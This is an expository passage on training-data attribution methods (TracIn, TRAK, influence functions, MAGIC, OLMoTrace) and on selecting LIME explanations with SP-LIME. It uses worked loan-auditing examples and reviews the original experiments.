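TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happens when a training step uses z. The step moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so the loss on t falls by about η∇L(z, θ)·∇L(t, θ). If the two gradients point the same way, learning from z also helps with t. Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole run, so TracIn uses k saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

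TracIn(z, t) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(t, θᵢ), for i = 1 to k

TracIn divides the total fall in loss among the training examples without changing the dataset, so it differs from leave-one-out influence. Each of the 100 copies of record C would get a share of that fall, whereas deleting any one of them would have almost no effect. The bank cannot infer from a record's high TracIn score what the model would have predicted without that record.

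Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs and ranked the images by each one's score on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, so the comparison doesn't show how well influence functions would have done using the whole network.

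The choice of checkpoints affects the result. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, TracIn also overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients. Cosine similarity reduces this overestimate, as it does in nearest-neighbour searches.

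*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then applies a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. The original leave-one-out formula includes a correction for leverage, like the one that would have put record C first, but Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference in their tests.

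TRAK's developers judged its scores by how well they predict the results of retraining. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data, predicted each model's output by adding the scores of the examples in its half, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. On this measure, called the linear datamodeling score, TRAK matched a method that may need tens of thousands of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But shortening the projected gradients too much can make TRAK less accurate. In one test in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK picked the correct top example 68% of the time with projected gradients of 1,350 numbers, but only 26% of the time with 450.

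### Do the estimates match real retraining?

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually break both assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network with about 2,600 parameters.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were less accurate in larger networks. For handwritten digits, the correlation fell from 0.95 in a similarly small network to 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. In a tiny network that classified irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The estimates were better for the most influential training examples than for lower-ranked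 ones, so they may still be good enough to shortlist influential examples.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. This was partly a problem with the benchmark. When they trained the model a little longer without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Changes that large can hide the effect of deleting a single training image, so even perfect estimates might have had low correlations.

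Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of full retraining. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes. Influence functions describe a change that starts from the current parameters, while full retraining starts from random ones. In practice, researchers also add a constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Finally, most training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

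Bae and colleagues defined a target that allows for all three, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the current model would change if someone pushed it to fit z less well, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters. For networks that classified handwritten digits, they compared the influence estimates with the actual effects of removing randomly chosen examples:

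| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with retraining from current parameters | Correlation with PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The low figures in the middle columns are partly noise, because a random example rarely has much effect, but the last column shows that the calculation works. The PBRF seems a reasonable target for a developer who is looking for mislabelled records and wants to know which ones the current model depends on. It is the wrong target if the bank has to say whether it would have approved an applicant had it never held a certain record. To answer that, the bank should use the estimates to shortlist records, delete them and retrain, preferably several times with different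 random starts.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predicted the results of real retraining much more closely by fixing the random start and the order of the data. With these fixed, the method estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data. It works backwards through the whole training run to compute exactly how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the output. They tested it by removing random 1% subsets of the data and comparing predicted with actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

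The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, since TRAK was designed to predict the average over many training runs. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed, and the method works only if training is smooth, meaning that the output responds steadily to small changes in the weights of the examples. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the attributions depends on the recipe.

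### Language models

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output explained. That is practical for a small model or a short fine-tuning run, but not for pretraining a large language model, the first and longest stage of its training, which uses huge amounts of text. For pretraining, researchers rely on compressed gradients and rough approximations of the Hessian, and often score only a sample of the data.

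Researchers have used such approximations to apply influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for factual questions, which are unimpressive. In the study of those two models, documents supporting the fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, TrackStar, a gradient method, was worse than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, at finding documents that state a fact. These results don't prove that the influence scores were wrong, because a document can state a fact without being where the model learned it.

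To check that directly, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed all the sentences with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the property, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. The methods they tested found relevant sentences on average, but these did not always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the property and the size of the model.

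A model can learn a property, such as a grammatical construction, from sentences that lack it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of 15 grammatical phenomena by Dai and colleagues. Among sentences that did not contain the construction being studied, removing the most influential ones lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Anyone who checks influential documents only for the exact fact or phrase would dismiss such indirect evidence.

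The training sentences that influence "The boy hurt himself" may simply be about boys or injuries. To isolate what favoured one pronoun over the other, Sindlinger and colleagues also subtract each training sentence's influence on "The boy hurt herself" from its influence on the original sentence.

The choice of method strongly affects which documents a user sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods of the same type, such as gradient-based methods, agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers filter or reweight a large language model's data. Documents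 listed as influential are therefore best treated as candidates until someone has retrained the model without them and compared the result with retraining without a random set of the same size.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on text it generated, once to make that text more likely and once to make it less likely. They then check which training samples' losses change most. The method did better than earlier ones on influence metrics, but it too starts from the finished model and does not show what training without those samples would have produced.

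### Matching text instead of measuring influence

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the full training data of the institute's OLMo language models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching passages, keeps those made of rarer words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by BM25. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

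The search doesn't use the model, so a different model that wrote the same answer would get the same documents. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents as having caused the output, or as evidence that it is true. The documents are useful in other ways. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a matching web page and judge whether the page was reliable.

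Exact matching can miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up the matching passage, and in longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first.

A match can also have played no part in the model's answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solved a competition problem with a calculation that appears word for word in its training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the method from thousands of similar calculations and would have written the same thing without having seen that line. To find out, researchers would have to remove every copy of the line, retrain the model and give it the same problem.

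## Picking a small set of explained predictions with SP-LIME

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), helps an auditor see how the bank's model behaves overall. It gives her a handful of real applications, each with a short list of the features that mattered most to the model's prediction. It explains each instance in a pool with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), then picks the few whose explanations together show the most important features. SP stands for "submodular pick", after a mathematical property of the score that guides the choice. Influential training records don't give her this overall view, because a search for them usually starts from one prediction, and prototypes summarise the data without showing which features the model uses.

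The explanations matter because some faults are hard to see in records and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model that relies on the number will do well on test data from the same source and badly elsewhere. Someone reading patient records would probably never suspect this problem, but an explanation that lists the ID number as a reason makes it obvious.

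### Explaining one prediction with LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs around one instance, x:

1. Describe x by components that are either on or off. In a document, each distinct word is a component. In a photograph, the components are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and switching one off means greying it out.
2. Create N altered versions of x. For each version, choose at random how many components to keep and which ones, and switch the others off.
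3. Send each version z to the black box and record f(z), the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to x with the kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The distance D is cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.
5. Fit a linear model g with at most K components that makes Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible. Here z′ records which components of z are on.

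The weights in g are the explanation. A positive weight means the component raised the probability of the class, and a negative weight means it lowered it.

The components can differ from the features that the classifier uses. A text classifier may work with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but LIME can still explain its predictions using the words in the text. The limit K also keeps the explanation readable, since nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of weights. Finding the best K components would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso, a type of regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It relaxes the penalty until K components have non-zero weights, then fits those weights again without the penalty.

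Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The proximity weights define what "around x" means. Suppose the bank's model also reads the loan officer's notes. It gives a refusal probability of 0.9 when the notes contain both "missed" and "payment", and 0.1 otherwise. Leaving other words aside, the notes have four possible versions, one with both words, two with a single word and one with neither. If the kernel is so narrow that the version with neither word hardly counts, the linear model gives each word a weight of 0.8, which is how far the probability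 falls when someone deletes one of them. If all four versions count equally, the linear model gives each word a weight of 0.4 and is wrong by 0.2 on every version.

The first fit is better near the original notes but much worse far from them. It gives an impossible probability of −0.7 when both words are gone. Adding up LIME weights to predict the effect of a large change can therefore give a badly wrong answer, even when the explanation is accurate locally.

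Developers rarely set the kernel width. The official package, lime, uses a fixed width of 25 for text. At that width, a version that keeps half of the document's distinct words counts about half as much as the original, and one that keeps a quarter counts about 14% as much. Heavily cut versions of the document therefore still influence an explanation that is meant to be local.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. First, the components may be unable to represent what the model does. For example, no selection of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. Second, the model may behave too irregularly near x for any linear model to approximate it. A user can check the fit by comparing g with f on the altered versions. The package reports this as R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. For the loan officer's notes,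 R² is 0.67 when all four versions count equally.

### Turning explanations into a coverage score

LIME produces one explanation per instance, which is far more than anyone will read. Ribeiro and colleagues use a budget, B, for the number of explanations that a person is willing to look at. SP-LIME then works as follows:

1. Explain all n instances in the pool with LIME.
2. Put the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of instance i, or 0 if the explanation leaves that feature out.
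3. Give each feature an importance, I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), where the sum runs over all instances.
4. Score any set V of instances by its coverage, c(V, W, I). This is the sum of I_j over every feature j that has W_ij > 0 for at least one instance i in V.
5. Start with an empty set and repeatedly add the instance that raises coverage most, until the set has B instances.

Step 2 uses absolute weights because a feature can push different predictions in different directions. A large loan amount might count against most applicants but in favour of a few with valuable collateral. If the weights kept their signs, these effects would partly cancel out, and the amount would look less important than it is.

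Adding up the weights gives more importance to features that explain many instances, as Ribeiro and colleagues intended. They don't say why they take the square root, but it reduces the advantage of the most common features. Suppose one document's explanation contains a single word with a total weight of 100 across the pool, and another's contains four words with a total weight of 9 each. With the square root, the first document scores 10 and the second scores 12, so the second is the better pick. Without it, the scores are 100 and 36. The formula in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, has no square root, so a program based on it may pick different documents.

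Coverage counts each feature only once, so a second explanation with the same features as the first does not increase it. Unlike MMD-critic, SP-LIME may pick two very similar applicants if the model relied on different features for each.

SP-LIME counts a feature as covered however small its weight is in the chosen instance. If income has a weight of 0.01 in the first pick, a later application in which income decided the outcome adds no coverage for income. The limit on K reduces this problem, because a feature appears in an instance's explanation only if it is among the K selected for that instance.

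### An example with three applications

Suppose the pool contains three loan applications and the auditor has time to read two explanations. With K = 2, LIME produces the weights below, in arbitrary units.

| | Income | Debt | Late payments | Age | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| x3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of weights | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | |
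| Importance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |

Greedy selection starts with x3, which covers income and debt, for a score of 3 + 3 = 6. After that, x1 adds only late payments and x2 adds only age, so either one raises the score by 2, to 8. The best pair is x1 and x2, which covers all four features and scores 10. Greedy selection misses it because x3 has the highest score on its own and the method never removes an earlier pick.

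The loss may matter more than one would expect from the scores. If the program breaks the tie in favour of x1, the auditor sees explanations with income, debt and late payments, but does not learn that the model also uses age. In many places a bank that uses age in lending decisions has to meet legal conditions, so this could be what she most needs to know. A program can easily use the table W to list the uncovered features and their importances below the chosen explanations.

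She can also raise the importance of age from 2 to 5, which gives x2 the highest coverage at the start, 8. Greedy selection then picks x2 first and adds x1, which contributes income and late payments, so it finds the best pair. The guarantee described next holds for any importances that are zero or more, so it still applies.

### Why greedy selection reaches 63% of the best coverage

The auditor can find the best set by trying them all only if the pool is small, because a pool of 2,000 documents has about 88 quadrillion sets of six. Finding the best set is also NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is both fast and exact on every large case. Greedy selection needs only about 12,000 coverage calculations to choose six documents from 2,000. Because coverage is submodular, there is a limit to how far the greedy set's coverage can fall below the best possible.

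A score for sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for any set S contained in a set T, and any instance i outside T:

c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ≥ c(T ∪ {i}) − c(T)

Coverage has this property. Adding instance i to a set increases coverage by the total importance of the features that i shows and the set does not. T shows every feature that S shows, so any feature that is new to T is also new to S. Since no importance is negative, i adds at least as much to S as to T. In the example, x1 adds 5 to an empty set but only 2 to a set that contains x3.

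The proof also needs two simpler facts: an empty set has zero coverage, and adding an instance never lowers coverage. Let OPT be the coverage of the best set of B instances, and let the gap be OPT minus the coverage that greedy selection has reached so far. The argument, which Scarlett (2024) sets out in the lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 5*, goes like this:

1. Imagine adding all B instances of the best set to the current greedy set. The combined set covers at least OPT, so these B instances together add at least the whole gap.
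2. Add them one at a time. By submodularity, each one adds no more than it would if it were the only addition to the current set.
3. The B separate gains therefore add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them is no smaller than gap/B.
4. Greedy selection takes the largest gain available, so its next pick also closes at least 1/B of the gap. At most (1 − 1/B) of the gap remains.
5. The gap starts at OPT. After B picks, it is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × OPT.
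6. The number (1 − 1/B)^B is always less than 1/e, or about 0.368. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of OPT.

In the example, OPT is 10 and B is 2. The first pick must gain at least 10/2 = 5, and x3 gains 6. This leaves a gap of 4, so the second pick must gain at least 4/2 = 2, and x1 gains exactly 2.

For a small budget, the exact formula in step 5 gives a slightly better guarantee than 63%. The guarantee is 75% for two picks, 67% for six and 65% for ten. The example reached 80%.

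The guarantee goes back to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*. In *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, Feige (1998) studied the same kind of problem, covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets. He proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage on every such problem unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has ruled out.

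The 63% is a share of the best coverage that B instances could achieve, not of all the features, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanations capture. If even the best six documents cover only half of the total importance, greedy selection could cover about a third of it.

### Doing better than the guarantee

Scarlett notes that greedy selection often does much better than its worst case. The auditor can check this for her own pool. Because coverage is submodular, the best set of B instances can't cover more than the current set does plus the B largest gains still available. After greedy selection has picked x3 and x1, the only gain still available is the 2 that x2 would add. The best pair covers at most 8 + 2 = 10, so the greedy pair has at least 80% of the best coverage. This check takes one more pass through the pool and doesn't require knowing the best set.

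If the result is poor, she can run greedy selection once from every possible first pick and keep the best set. Nemhauser and Wolsey analysed this approach in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (1978). With a budget of two, it always finds the best pair, since it tries every first pick with its best partner. In the example, starting from x1 makes x2 the next pick, which gives a coverage of 10. With a budget of six, the guarantee rises from 67% to 73%. For 2,000 documents, this takes about 20 million coverage calculations instead of 12,000, but each is only a short sum.

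A shortcut called lazy greedy reduces the number of calculations. An instance's gain never rises as the set grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The program sorts the instances by these limits and recalculates gains from the top, stopping when one recalculated gain is at least as large as every remaining limit. Each step adds as much coverage as it would with the ordinary greedy method, and *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization* (2015), a blog post on the proof, reports that the speed-up is usually enormous.

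Scarlett shows that greedy selection with twice as many picks reaches at least 86% of the best coverage for the original budget, and 99.3% with five times as many. This helps when extra picks are easy to add, as in some sensor-placement problems, but it is less useful here because the reader's patience limits B.

### Choosing K, B and the pool

Anyone who runs SP-LIME with the package's standard settings gets a somewhat different procedure from the one that Ribeiro and colleagues used.

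| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Default in lime |
|---|---|---|
| Features per explanation (K) | 6 or 10 in tests with people | 10 |
| Explanations shown (B) | 6 or 10 in the same tests | 5 |
| Altered versions per instance (N) | 5,000 when timing the method, 15,000 in simulations | 5,000 for text and tables |
| Selecting the K features | Lasso | Forward selection if K is 6 or less, otherwise the highest weights |
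| Fitting the weights | Least squares | Ridge regression, which penalises large weights |
| Pool | All the instances supplied | 1,000 instances drawn at random |

Forward selection adds one feature at a time, while the "highest weights" option fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest contributions. Raising K from 6 to 7 also changes how the package chooses features, so a developer testing the effect of K alone should set the selection method by hand.

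K and B together determine how much the auditor has to read. Six explanations with six features each contain 36 weights, and ten with ten contain 100. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle and could differ between instances, but they used a constant value. With a larger K, each instance can cover more features, so fewer instances are needed to reach a given coverage, but each explanation is longer and often ends with weak features.

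*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) warns that each further explanation may make the model harder to understand, which is a reason to keep B small. The auditor can use the gains from greedy selection to decide when to stop. These gains never increase from one pick to the next, so if the seventh explanation would add only 1% of the total importance, no later pick can add more than 1%. She should still check the list of uncovered features before stopping, because one of them might matter for reasons that its importance doesn't reflect.

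The pool affects which instances SP-LIME can pick and the importance it calculates for each feature. If one application in 1,000 comes from a certain group, a random pool of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. Even when the group is present, features that affect only its members' predictions have small sums. A feature with a weight of 4 in a single application has an importance of 2, while one with a weight of 0.1 in all 1,000 applications has an importance of 10.

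An auditor who cares about small groups can choose the pool with them in mind, for example by taking equal numbers of applications from each region or age band. The importances then describe that pool instead of the bank's usual applicants. She could also run SP-LIME separately on approvals and refusals, or on the model's known errors. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so she can include applications with no recorded outcome, such as those from this month whose loans nobody has repaid yet.

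SP-LIME can also help someone choose between two classifiers. For this, Ribeiro and colleagues changed the greedy step to alternate between the two classifiers' explanations.

### Several classes

LIME explains one class at a time. With two classes this hardly matters, because anything that raises the probability of approval lowers the probability of refusal by the same amount. If the two explanations use the same selected features, their weights differ only in sign, so the absolute values in W are identical.

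If the bank can also refer an application to a human, the user has to decide which class each row of W should explain. Madsen and colleagues define SP-LIME with the class that the model predicts for each instance, which is also the package's default. The income column then combines income's effects on approvals, refusals and referrals. Once SP-LIME has picked an approval whose explanation includes income, showing how income affects referrals adds nothing to the coverage score. An auditor interested in referrals can run the method on the referral probability alone, or give each feature-class pair its own column, which will require more explanations to cover.

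The package also lets the user request several classes at once, but this can make the selection unreliable. Its code adds each feature's signed weights across the classes before it takes absolute values. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.26, −0.18 and −0.08 for three classes, they add up to zero, although the feature affects every class. Class probabilities always add up to 1, so if the user requests all the classes and the explanations use the same features, the weights cancel for every feature and SP-LIME's picks depend on rounding errors. Adding the absolute weights instead would avoid this.

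### Tables and bins

In a table, a number such as income has no obvious "off" state. By default, the package divides each numerical feature into quartiles, four bins with equal shares of the training data. A component is on when the altered value falls in the same bin as the applicant's own value. An explanation might therefore give a weight to "income below $28,000" instead of to income in general. Users can also choose deciles or bins based on the class labels.

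SP-LIME treats each bin as a separate feature. This is useful if the auditor wants to see how the model handles both low and high incomes, but covering every bin takes more explanations. Four features with four bins each produce up to 16 columns. An application falls into only one bin per feature, so it can cover at most four columns. Covering all 16 takes at least four applications when K is 4 and at least eight when K is 2. With deciles, these minimums rise to ten and twenty.

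Binning also increases a feature's total importance, because each column's importance is the square root of its total weight. If income has a total weight of 36 in a single column, its importance is 6. If the same weight is spread evenly over four bins, each bin has an importance of √9 = 3, for a total of 12. A yes-or-no feature with the same total weight would have at most about 8.5 across its two values. Numerical features can therefore dominate the selection partly because they have more bins.

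If the user turns binning off, each numerical feature has one column. But if K is at least as large as the number of features, every explanation then normally contains every feature, so all applications have the same coverage and the choice between them is arbitrary. This would happen with the bank's four-feature table at the default K of 10. Setting K to 2, as in the worked example, makes coverage informative again.

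The source of the altered values also affects the explanation. By default, the package draws numerical values from a distribution centred on the average of the training data. For an applicant with an unusually high income, this produces mostly ordinary incomes, so the explanation depends heavily on how the model treats people unlike her. An option centres the distribution on the applicant instead.

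### The cost of explaining the whole pool

Almost all of SP-LIME's running time goes into computing the LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered versions of the input, took under 3 seconds on a laptop. At that rate, explaining predictions for 2,000 documents would take less than 100 minutes. For Inception, an image-recognition network, each explanation took them about ten minutes, so 2,000 photographs would take almost two weeks.

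These timings are from 2016 and used no parallel computing or graphics processors. The explanations don't depend on each other, so a developer can divide them among many machines. The number of queries is harder to reduce. Explaining 2,000 documents with 5,000 altered versions each requires 10 million calls to the model, which would cost an outside auditor $10,000 at a tenth of a cent per call.

Madsen and colleagues consider computation time a major challenge for SP-LIME. They describe how Sangroya and colleagues decided which instances were worth explaining by using formal concept analysis, which groups records by shared attributes. A simpler way to save time is to explain a random sample of the pool, as the package does, though this may leave out small groups. Using fewer altered versions also saves time, but it makes the weights noisier. Features near the cut-off for K may then enter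 or leave an explanation by chance, which changes W and possibly the selection.

### Why images remained an open problem

SP-LIME needs each column to mean the same thing in every row. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, so its weights can be added up. Superpixels don't correspond across images in this way, since the seventh superpixel might show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in another, and the sum of their weights would be meaningless.

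Giving every patch its own column doesn't help, because each column would then have a non-zero weight in only one row, and no two photographs would ever share a feature. Coverage would reduce to a separate score for each photograph, and greedy selection would take the B photographs with the highest scores. If the pool contained two nearly identical photographs with high scores, SP-LIME would pick both, since the coverage measure would no longer prevent repetition.

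Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing superpixels by colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a patch contains, or by other features, but leave this to future work. One possibility is to group patches that produce similar activations in a neural network and use each group as a column, so that all patches showing grass count as one feature. The selection would then depend on the network and grouping method used to measure similarity, and the auditor would have to check that the patches in each group show the same kind of thing.

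*ExplainReduce* (2025) doesn't need shared columns because its greedy selection covers instances instead of features. An instance is covered if at least one chosen local model predicts it accurately enough. Each local model must still be able to make predictions for instances other than its own, which a LIME model built on one photograph's patches can't do.

Text has a milder form of the same problem. Madsen and colleagues note that SP-LIME treats a document as a bag of words, which turns it into a row of a table but discards word order. "Late" gets one column whether the note says "never late" or "always late", so an explanation of either note can cover it. "Overdue" gets a separate column even if the model treats it the same as "late", so SP-LIME may use part of its budget to show both.

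## Judging whether an SP-LIME summary represents the model

A high coverage score means the picked explanations mention most of the important features. The auditor also needs to know whether reading them would help her notice a fault or predict what the model will do with a new application. Researchers have tested this by giving people and simulated users a task, and by measuring how well the picked explanations predict the model's outputs.

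### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues compared SP-LIME's picks with random picks in three experiments. In the first, simulated users had to choose the better of two classifiers. The researchers used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, so a classifier that had learned to use it would do worse there. The researchers repeatedly trained pairs of random forests to find pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%.

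The simulated user looked at B explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted each classifier's validation predictions that depended on marked features and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Across 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than any other combination of explanation and selection method. Its advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

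The design of the simulated-user experiment favours SP-LIME. The simulated user recognises every artificial feature it is shown, so its success depends on seeing as many of them as possible, and SP-LIME chooses examples that cover many different features. A real auditor may see a suspicious feature and not recognise it as a problem.

The second experiment used real people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They chose between two versions of the classifier that sorts texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from the original newsgroup posts, and the other from a cleaned version without many of the misleading words. The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to find out which classifier was better.

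| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Participants compared two classifiers side by side by looking at explanations of six documents, with six words in each explanation. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, and the documents were either submodular or random picks. There were 100 people in each of the four settings. People were good at finding the better classifier in every setting, while anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the worse one. Submodular picks greatly improved people's choices compared with random picks, and LIME did better than the simpler method with both.

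The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one pair of classifiers, and their faults were easy to see. A lay person can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but might not know whether a bank's model should use the age of an account. The number of participants is a smaller concern, because with 100 people per setting, the standard error of each result is at most five percentage points.

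In the third experiment, people tried to repair the worse classifier. Each participant read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words to remove, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Ten people worked on the original classifier. Five new people then worked on each of the ten results, and five more on each of the resulting 50 classifiers. This produced 250 final classifiers, each edited by three people in turn.

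Users removed an average of 200 words per path with SP-LIME and 157 with random picks. SP-LIME also led to higher accuracy on the web pages. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so a path took less than 11 minutes.

The accuracy is better evidence than the number of words removed. Three rounds of ten explanations with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, and random picks probably repeat more of them, so participants have fewer to remove. The 250 paths also branch from only ten first participants for each method, so they provide much less evidence than 250 independent paths would.

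A fourth experiment, on photographs of huskies and wolves, tested LIME's explanations but not SP-LIME's selection. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students the same ten predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The researchers chose the ten photographs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether SP-LIME would have found the two revealing mistakes. It also had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look alone may have helped.

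### What the coverage score leaves out

SP-LIME chooses examples using a coverage score that depends only on the sum of each column of the weight table W and on whether each entry is zero.

Because SP-LIME counts even a tiny weight as coverage, it can choose an instance whose explanation contains almost no information. Suppose the earlier example has a fourth loan application, x4, with a weight of 0.01 on every feature. It might come from a part of the data where the model refuses everyone, so changing the application hardly affects the output. Suppose also that K is now 4, so an explanation can list all the features, and that the first three explanations are unchanged.

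| | Income | Debt | Late payments | Age | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| x2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| x3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| x4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.0 |

Greedy selection picks x4 first because it covers every feature. No second pick can raise the score, so the program chooses the second application by its tie-breaking rule. The auditor therefore reads one explanation in which no feature has much weight and another whose selection is effectively arbitrary.

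In text, limiting each explanation to K words stops one document from covering the whole vocabulary, but a milder version of the problem remains. SP-LIME can choose a document whose words matter a great deal to predictions for other documents in the pool over one whose own words decided its prediction.

One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a proportion. The program divides each feature's largest weight in any picked explanation by its largest weight in the pool, then multiplies the result by the feature's importance. On this score x3 gets 6, x1 and x2 get 4.4, and x4 gets about 0.02. The new score is still submodular and never falls when the program adds an instance, so greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee.

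The signs of the weights don't affect a summary's coverage score either. If a large loan amount hurts some applicants and helps others, a summary that shows only one of these effects still gets full credit for the loan amount. Splitting each feature into two columns, one for positive weights and one for negative, would give a higher score to a summary that shows both.

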